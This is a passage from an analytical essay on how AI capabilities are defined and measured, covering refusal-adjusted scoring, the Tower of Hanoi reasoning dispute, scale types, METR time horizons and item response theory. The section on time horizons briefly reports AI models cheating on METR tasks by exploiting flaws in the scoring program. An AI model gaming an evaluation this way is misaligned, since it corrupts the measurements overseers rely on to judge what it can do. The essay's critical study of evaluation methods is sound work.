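The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a different account in 2024, starting from what people mean when they say that a model *can* do something. They hold that a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, including the prompt and the sampling settings, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions when it "tries". They count a model as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task, without assuming that the model has intentions.

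They suggest a behavioural test for trying. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when the evaluator makes a relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, though not necessarily to the right one. Its answer should stay the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of the symbol. A model told to reply 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Similarly, correct benchmark answers that a model has memorised are not evidence of a general ability, since the model would fail on new questions.

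To measure a capability in their sense, an evaluator discards the outputs that weren't attempts and looks at how often the rest succeed. Imagine that a model receives 100 chemistry questions, refuses 70, and gets 27 of the other 30 right:

P(correct) = P(attempt) × P(correct, given an attempt) = 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

The model's benchmark score is 27%, but Harding and Sharadin would look at its 90% success rate on the 30 questions it attempted. Voudouris and colleagues can reach a similar conclusion by attributing the refusals to a propensity. Their framework also helps with the problem that the model may have refused the hardest questions, which would make its success on the other 30 weak evidence about those it refused. The evaluator needs to compare attempts and refusals at the same level of demand.

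The two accounts disagree about a model that refuses every question under every prompt. Such a model makes no attempts to score, but "if it tries, it succeeds" might still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem and consider requiring that the relevant action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has some real probability of producing it. A model that would never produce the answer would then lack the capability. Voudouris and colleagues, however, allow that a system could be internally capable of devising a harmful chemical synthesis and never show it. They propose testing the system on harmless tasks with the same demands and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This requires showing that the harmless and harmful tasks share their demands, which is difficult.

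The second verdict seems more useful for judging the risk of misuse, because someone with access to the model's parameters may be able to train the refusals away. Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this by treating success after a small amount of retraining as indirect evidence that the original model had the capability.

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems with ordinary prompts and 85% with a strange prompt that few users would think of. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model has the capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough, provided that the prompt doesn't supply the answers. They recommend using different prompts for different models when comparing them, since a shared prompt can be as unfair as a shared harness. Voudouris and colleagues can treat the prompt as one of the features in π, which gives two curves, one for each prompt. Someone assessing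 the worst a model could do needs the 85% figure. An ordinary customer needs the 5% figure, which Harding and Sharadin would describe as a deployment-specific ability, for which the evaluator considers only the conditions that can arise in that deployment.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter definition than either account, under which a model is capable of a task if its probability of success, within a fixed budget of computation, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses. It makes the definition easy to apply, but the result depends on where it is set. On four-option questions, a threshold of 20% would credit a model that guesses at random with the capability. With any reasonable threshold, the model that refuses everything lacks the capability, whatever it could do after retraining.

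### Does low ability explain a failure?

If a model's mathematical ability means how often it succeeds, then "the model failed because its mathematical ability is low" only repeats that the model tends to fail. This looks like the kind of answer a candidate gives in a mock medical examination in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Asked why opium makes people sleep, he replies that it has a dormitive virtue, which just means a power to make people sleep.

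Even the candidate's answer has some content. It implies that people fell asleep because of something in the opium, not because the room was warm. Similarly, blaming a model's failure on a lack of ability implies that the grader worked and the question made sense. But this explains very little, and evaluators usually want more from a measurement.

The usual reply is that citing an ability is informative once the task's demands have been defined independently of the results. Suppose an evaluator has found, using other problems, that a model's success rate on arithmetic falls to one half at about five steps. The model then fails a nine-step problem with two-digit numbers. The evaluator can test whether it failed because of the number of steps. If so, the model should usually succeed on a three-step problem with similar numbers, and splitting the nine-step problem into three parts should help,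 but making the numbers smaller should not help much. If the model succeeded on all nine steps with smaller numbers, the number of steps would be the wrong explanation.

If an item counts as difficult just because systems fail it, the explanation "the system failed because the item was too difficult" can't be wrong. Voudouris and colleagues argue that item response theory, a family of statistical models, is circular in this way when its users infer difficulty from failure rates alone.

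Independent demands therefore answer much of the objection, but most of the explanation comes from the demand rather than the estimate. The estimate of five steps summarises where the curve falls, while evidence could refute the claim that the number of steps makes the difference. A demand defined in advance may still be the wrong one. An evaluator could also count the words in each problem, but problems with more steps tend to have more words, so the evaluator would have to vary the two separately to find out which one matters. Even a correct claim about steps doesn't explain why extra steps cause trouble.

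### Summaries, networks and mechanisms

Some researchers can use the concept of a capability without treating it as a cause of behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as "a regularity in model behavior" across groups of similar items. If a model does consistently poorly on one group, that suggests what kind of training data to add. An isolated failure doesn't count as a weakness, since it might come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer. A good summary of the results may be enough for choosing training data in this way.

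A summary of a system's past behaviour can predict its behaviour on new items that resemble the old ones, but it may fail when the items change. Suppose a system fails long arithmetic questions only because they have more steps. Word count will then predict its failures well until someone shortens the questions without removing any steps. To test whether a claimed disposition is more than a summary, an evaluator can change the feature that is supposed to matter, keep the others fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

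A second rival explanation comes from psychology. Researchers who treat depression as a latent variable take it to be a common cause of insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration. On a network view, the symptoms cause each other, so they need not have a common cause. For example, insomnia makes people tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. Similarly, language models' scores in mathematics, coding and logic might rise together because of a general ability, or because learning to keep track of variables in code also helps with algebra.

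Correlations between scores may not show whether skills affect each other directly, as in the network view, or depend on a shared general ability, as in the latent-variable view. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues explain in *Network Psychometrics* (2018) that some network models are statistically equivalent to some latent-variable models, so both fit the same data equally well. Training a model only on code and testing whether its algebra improves could help. The network view predicts an improvement if the two skills are linked. But an improvement wouldn't refute the latent-variable view, because the training may also have raised a general ability.

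The dispositional account is compatible with either outcome, because θ can stand for many specific capabilities, which need not have a common cause. The network view casts doubt on broad labels such as "mathematical ability" if people take them to name a single thing inside the model. A curve showing how success falls with the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on whether such a thing exists.

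Others will want an explanation that gives a mechanism. Chemists eventually replaced the dormitive virtue with an account of how morphine acts on receptors in the nervous system, which is a much better explanation. Voudouris and colleagues reply that measuring dispositions is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. An evaluator doesn't need to know what goes wrong inside a model to find the level of difficulty at which it fails.

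They seem right about measurement, since people could measure the force that breaks a glass long before they understood how cracks spread. It is less clear that they can ignore mechanisms when extrapolating to tasks too difficult or dangerous to test. A model might fail at long calculations because it makes occasional random slips, or because it loses its place in the procedure. Both causes could produce much the same curve over the range tested, but the causes would call for different remedies and could lead to different results on longer tasks.

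### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a study by researchers at Apple started a public argument over exactly these questions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles whose size can be set precisely:

| Puzzle | What grows | Fewest moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | *n* disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
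| Checker Jumping: swap two rows of coloured pieces | *n* pieces of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is present | *n* pairs | 11 for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks | *n* blocks | rises roughly in line with *n* |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). A simulator checked every move. This design comes close to the dispositional recipe because it fixes the subjects, defines the demand in advance and repeats the runs at each level.

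On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at about eight disks, which take 255 moves. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed generalisable problem-solving capabilities.

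Data from Shojaee and colleagues count against the explanation that a puzzle's difficulty is simply the number of moves it takes. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically by the fourth move. These results can test the explanation because the number of moves is defined independently of how well models perform. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples may be rarer in training data, and they mostly restrict their claims about complexity to comparisons within one puzzle.

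*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, gives another reason why length is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search among alternatives. The comment mainly argues, however, that the design of the test caused the collapse. Its three specific criticisms don't all hold up equally well.

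The first concerns the limit on output. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the list for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But the final list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. If that were the usual reason, the failures would be non-attempts in Harding and Sharadin's sense and would provide little evidence about capability.

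Yet Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that merely cut its list short would not need to make a wrong move. The collapse also remained when they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised study, and when they set the temperature to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with random sampling but collapsed on them at temperature zero.

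The criticism of River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original study marked models as failing puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They answer that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the puzzle can be solved with three pairs.

Lawsen's remaining criticism involved a small experiment that asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a strong statistical claim, but the result is not surprising, since programs for this puzzle are common. However, the experiment changes *v*, because writing a program that solves the puzzle and carrying out hundreds of moves by hand are different behaviours, and a model can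 be good at one and bad at the other. The experiment is evidence against the broad conclusion that the models don't understand how to solve the puzzle, but it doesn't show that they could have written out the moves.

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still struggled at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, failing from four disks onwards. The copies kept making legal moves but often went back and forth without making progress.

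The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, and it had little trouble with the two-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is also a poor measure of demand. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the difficulty comes from configurations with very few ways to reach a solution.

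*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) examined why success on the Tower of Hanoi falls. It asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in a random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy again collapsed as *c* grew. The paper's mathematical model of accumulating small random errors fitted the results, which it takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning. The good fit gives this explanation some support, but it doesn't rule out every other mechanism that would produce the same curve.

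If small errors explain the Apple results, they must become more frequent as the puzzle grows, because a constant chance of error on every move doesn't fit those results. If Claude solves five disks 95% of the time, a constant error rate would give it a success rate of 0.95^(255/31), or about 66%, on eight disks. The actual rate was close to zero. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude could make its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

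A system built around a model can get much further than the model alone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that breaks the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into small steps. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. An error rate of one in a thousand moves would give only a 36% chance of getting through the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and practically no chance with 20 disks. MAKER's result is for the whole system, so it doesn't contradict the collapse of models working alone, but it does show that the collapse is a poor guide to what people can build with them.

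The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that several reasoning models from 2025 could reliably write out Tower of Hanoi solutions for up to about seven disks. The evidence for a general limit on reasoning is much weaker, because the apparent difficulty depends heavily on the puzzle and the form of the answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the two disputed flaws by using only the Tower of Hanoi and stopping at eight disks, but it therefore can't show how far the result extends to other problems.

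The limit for 2025 models may not apply to current ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that performance collapses sharply once the number of moves exceeds a model's "state-tracking capacity". The study came out before the GPT-6 models, which may manage larger puzzles. Its explanation also risks being circular, like the dormitive virtue, unless someone measures state-tracking separately from success on the puzzle. The design in *LEAD* (2026) could be used for this. It gives the model the optimal strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, so an evaluator can see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then lost track of the disks.

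## What the numbers mean: scales and units

A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle has twice as many disks as a five-disk one and takes 33 times as many moves. Neither ratio measures how much harder the larger puzzle is for a model. The same problem affects claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, or that progress is speeding up. Whether such claims mean anything depends on the kind of scale the numbers are on.

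### Four kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted them by the changes one can make to all the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Code numbers for types of error | These two errors are of the same type |
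| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places on a leaderboard | Model A ranks above model B |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | This gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, time | This is twice as long as that |

Later theorists concluded from this that a claim is meaningful only if every permitted change to the numbers leaves its truth unchanged. "20°C is twice as hot as 10°C" fails this test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "The rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C" passes, because the rises in Fahrenheit are 18 and 9 degrees. The truth of a claim that fails depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, so the claim isn't exactly false.

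Claims about the pace of AI progress need at least an interval scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Changing the index's zero or unit would not change the 1.9. But if the index only puts models in order, someone could stretch its upper end and get 3, or compress it and get 1, without changing that order. A confidence interval for a fitted trend doesn't account for this kind of rescaling.

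### Michell's objection

Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, which is about as permissive as NIST's definition. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), is stricter because it requires the numbers to preserve relations among the things measured. For length, one can lay two rods end to end and check that together they match a third. If such comparisons satisfy certain axioms, one theorem establishes that numbers can represent them, and a second establishes how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. That freedom determines the scale type, so analysts can't simply declare that they have an interval scale.

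In Perrier's AI version, the things are AI systems, the relation is "is at least as capable as", and the axioms include transitivity. Even transitivity can fail if one model counts as more capable than another when it wins on most kinds of task. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on law, and C > A > B on translation. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of numbers can represent the relation.

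Nobody can lay two models' mathematical abilities end to end. In 1964 Luce and Tukey showed that intervals can sometimes come from order alone, if two factors such as ability and demand jointly produce an outcome. One condition concerns trade-offs. If model B does at least as well on hard items as A does on medium ones, and C does at least as well on medium items as B does on easy ones, then C must do at least as well on hard items as A does on easy ones. Suppose the success rates are these:

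| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Model C | 95% | 86% | 60% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but C's 60% on hard items is below A's 80% on easy ones, which breaks the condition. No response curve that depends only on ability minus demand can fit those rates exactly.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that his colleagues mostly skip this kind of test. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argues that researchers should establish empirically that an attribute is a quantity before they build instruments to measure it. Psychologists instead assumed that abilities are quantities, and Stevens's definition made the assumption look harmless. The objection also applies to AI evaluators who fit an ability to test scores. For example, Zhou and colleagues claim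 a ratio scale for their ratings of demand, but they need more evidence for that claim than a model that fits the data well.

Michell also objects that the statistical models seem to get their intervals from noise, so better measurement would make the intervals disappear. If items were perfect, every AI model above an item's threshold would pass it and every model below would fail it. A model that passed the ten easiest items would then be better than one that passed only nine, but the data would not show by how much. One possible answer is that a smooth curve carries real information if the subject's success really is a matter of chance, and not just a product of measurement error. That is easier to investigate in AI than in psychology, because an evaluator can run the same model on the same item hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

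### Is progress slowing down?

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 85% on one benchmark. The gains are 20 and then 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. If each score *p* is converted to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the unit of the logistic response curve, the gains are about 0.85 and 0.89, so progress seems roughly steady. A gain in log-odds equals the gain in ability if all the items have the same demand and the slope is 1.

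| Unit | First gain (50% to 70%) | Second gain (70% to 85%) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | slows |
| Share of remaining failures removed | 40% | 50% | speeds up |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.89 | speeds up slightly |
| Units of a normal (bell-curve) response model | 0.52 | 0.51 | slows slightly |

The logistic and normal curves have almost the same shape, and few benchmarks provide enough data to choose between them. Yet the choice determines whether progress appears to have sped up. Percentage points are a good ratio scale for how many of the benchmark's questions a model gets right. But as evidence about ability, the three scores establish little more than the order of the models.

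The choice of scale can also change which model has the higher average. If model A scores 90% and 50% on two benchmarks and model B scores 71% on both, B has the higher average, 71% to 70%. If the scores are converted to log-odds before averaging, A has the higher average, 1.10 to 0.90. A leaderboard that averages percentages therefore depends on a choice of scale, even if it only publishes ranks.

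### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

In the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) turns these difficulties into a general argument about charts of AI progress, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale of capability, and claims such as "ten times better" need a ratio scale.
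2. Getting from a number to capability takes two "hops", from the measurement to the thing it measured and from there to what people care about. Order can survive loose links, but the size of a gap survives only if both links are almost lawlike.
3. No current measure of AI has links that tight.
4. Current measures can therefore rank systems, at least roughly, but can't show how far apart they are.

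The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Lewis supports with examples from sport. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is very nearly what people mean by speed. Running speed helps a footballer, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Scouts can still rank players without any scale of footballing ability.

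For the third premise, he considers two candidate measures, benchmark scores and prediction error. A benchmark score of zero seldom means complete incapacity, 100% seldom means mastery, and the value of the scores in between depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be useless, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts could be transformative. Prediction error, which developers use to track how well a model predicts the next word, is precise, but it resembles a person's reaction time. Reaction time correlates with intelligence, but nobody thinks that halving it makes someone twice as intelligent.

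Head-to-head contests can give ratings on a ratio scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the Elo ratings used in chess, A beats B with probability *S*ᴀ / (*S*ᴀ + *S*ʙ), where each *S* is a player's strength. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Being good at a game means nearly the same thing as being likely to win it. But a model that beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, isn't obviously a thousand times better at writing software.

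An evaluator could apply the same mathematics to questions. If every question has the same slope, a gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of answering each one correctly, and the scale has real intervals. But those intervals measure the odds of answering those questions, which Lewis calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing". If the evaluator instead lets each benchmark have its own curve shape, the model can fit more data, but the scale only ranks the systems.

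He also argues that benchmarks depend on the models they test, because people design them to separate the current leaders. When developers moved to reasoning models in 2024, new benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The apparent acceleration that year may partly reflect the new tests. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the acceleration could also be real.

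One commenter on the essay objected that temperature, the essay's model of a good scale, isn't simple either. Thermometers that use different physical effects can agree at 0°C and 100°C and disagree elsewhere, and someone could still insist that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. On this view, engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then test whether the quantities predict the outcomes.

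This seems to count in metrology's favour. Physicists prefer the kelvin scale because so many laws take a simple form in it, and the intervals on a scale of AI capability could be justified in the same way. Lewis allows for this, but notes that different liquids expand almost in proportion to each other, while the leading measures of AI follow curves of different shapes. AI also has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

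Another commenter objected that the Epoch index and METR's time horizons express the same progress in different units. He had already accepted that, and it doesn't show which unit is proportional to capability. A third commenter, who runs a quarterly assessment of AI, avoids a capability scale by asking a panel how likely it is that AI is close to a defined threshold, but concedes that defining the threshold raises the same questions of validity.

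Lewis recommends specific questions, and considers economic indicators the least bad summary. Dollars are at least a unit people care about. One reply agreed that revenue is "a pretty nice number" and added that if its trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years, so a trend can be unsafe to extrapolate even when the unit is good.

His argument is most convincing against a single axis for general AI capability. It is weaker against narrow claims, such as that a model's 50% point on arithmetic has moved from five steps to ten. "Twice as many steps" is meaningful, and is doubtful only if read as "twice as good at arithmetic".

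### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI capability in a unit from outside AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
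2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
3. It runs the model six times on each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the demand.
5. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and often also 80%.

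With *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

This is the response curve from before, with log₂ *h* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the demand. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter, a factor of about 5. The 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. With a slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would need many more very short tasks.

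The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts otherwise unrelated tests on one scale. Most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR could combine tasks that take a person one second with tasks that take eight hours, and so compare GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs. Time also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another. In principle,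 a model's time horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested.

### What an hour leaves out

Critics disputed the choice of unit from the start. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but said that measuring their difficulty by how long people take was a flawed premise. METR's data partly support him. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for GPT-5, most of those tasks would have given mixed results. The horizon is a fair summary of the group, but it can't be used to predict which third a new task belongs to.

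Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's difficulty scale also comes from a statistical model, so the true intervals remain uncertain, but the result undermines the assumption that each doubling is the same amount of progress.

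The number of hours also depends on who does the work. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's code. He suggests that human time grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to the worker's ability. If so, a more skilled group of testers would divide every task's time by roughly the same factor, which would shorten all the horizons without changing how often they double. The same relationship would also mean that exponential growth in horizons could come from linear growth in ability.

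He gives the example of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to treat the minutes as amounts of capability. It is no objection to the horizon as a number of minutes, because any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its entire previous value.

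The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that it fails, and when METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it acknowledged that relatively few remained. Few of the long tasks have measured human times. Where METR lacks a reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, according to its post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). Since May, its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

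A model's headline figure, its 50% horizon, can also fall when the model becomes more reliable. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon rises.

Statistical methods can't settle how to score runs in which a model cheated. METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. Whether such a run counts as a failure depends on what the time horizon is supposed to measure, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring program hasn't done the task but may still be able to do it.

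A one-hour task in METR's collection may not be equivalent to a one-hour task elsewhere. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the small, unrepresentative sample of human testers and the artificial tasks, which involve no other people or AI agents and seldom penalise mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in October, the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each range represented by its midpoint on a log scale, gives a slope of about 0.46 per doubling, a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

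In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on Anthropic's internal index into hours. The rest suggests that describing the tasks and the workers is as important as reporting the horizon itself.

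METR has since changed the tasks, and in November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should help with the upper end of the scale. Tasks that call for judgement are harder to place on it, because people who spend the same number of hours on one may disagree about who succeeded.

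## Estimating ability from the results of many systems

METR estimates how hard a task is from how long people take to complete it. Item response theory uses only the systems' results. An item counts as difficult if capable systems fail it, and a system counts as capable if it passes difficult items. Neither difficulty nor ability is known at the start, but a computer can estimate both from one table of results. Each system's value is a population-based estimate, because the calculation includes the results of all the other systems.

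Psychologists developed these methods partly to compare people who had taken different exams. AI evaluators have much the same problem, since developers rarely test their models on the same set of benchmarks.

### From a table of results to a scale

The simplest version is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

This is the logistic response curve with a slope of 1, and with the item's difficulty *b* in place of its demand. An evaluator can rate a demand by reading the item, whereas the difficulty is whatever number best fits the results. The two-parameter model also gives each item its own slope *a*:

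P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

For a system with ability 1, the chances of success on three items would be:

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 (Rasch) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Slope 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Slope 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% |

In practice the evaluator has only the passes and failures and has to work backwards. For the Rasch model, the procedure is roughly this:

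1. Make a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, and enter 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Some cells can stay blank.
2. Set every ability and difficulty to zero, so that every predicted chance of success is 50%.
3. Multiply together the predicted probabilities of all the results that actually occurred. This product is the likelihood.
4. Raise the ability of each system that passed more items than predicted, and lower the ability of each that passed fewer. Raise the difficulty of each item that fewer systems passed than predicted, and lower the others.
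5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no change increases the likelihood. The values at that point are the maximum-likelihood estimates.
6. Choose a zero for the scale, for example by making the average difficulty zero.

Suppose the difficulty estimates for three items have settled at −1, 0 and 1, and one system passed the first two items and failed the third. The likelihood of those results is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.32 if the system's ability is 1, and 0.23 if it is 2. The likelihood is highest at an ability of about 0.8, where the expected number of passes is two, the same as the actual number. A system that failed the easiest item and passed the other two would also get 0.8, because the estimate in the Rasch model depends only on how many items a system passed. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's slope.

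Step 6 is necessary because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Even the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the assumed shape of the curve, as the conversions between percentages and log-odds showed.

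The procedure also gives no finite ability estimate for a system that passes every item, because raising its ability always increases the likelihood. Many programs therefore penalise extreme values. Fitting abilities and difficulties jointly can exaggerate the differences in difficulty between items when each system takes only a few. With two items, the estimated difference approaches twice the true difference as the number of systems grows.

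### Testing with fewer items

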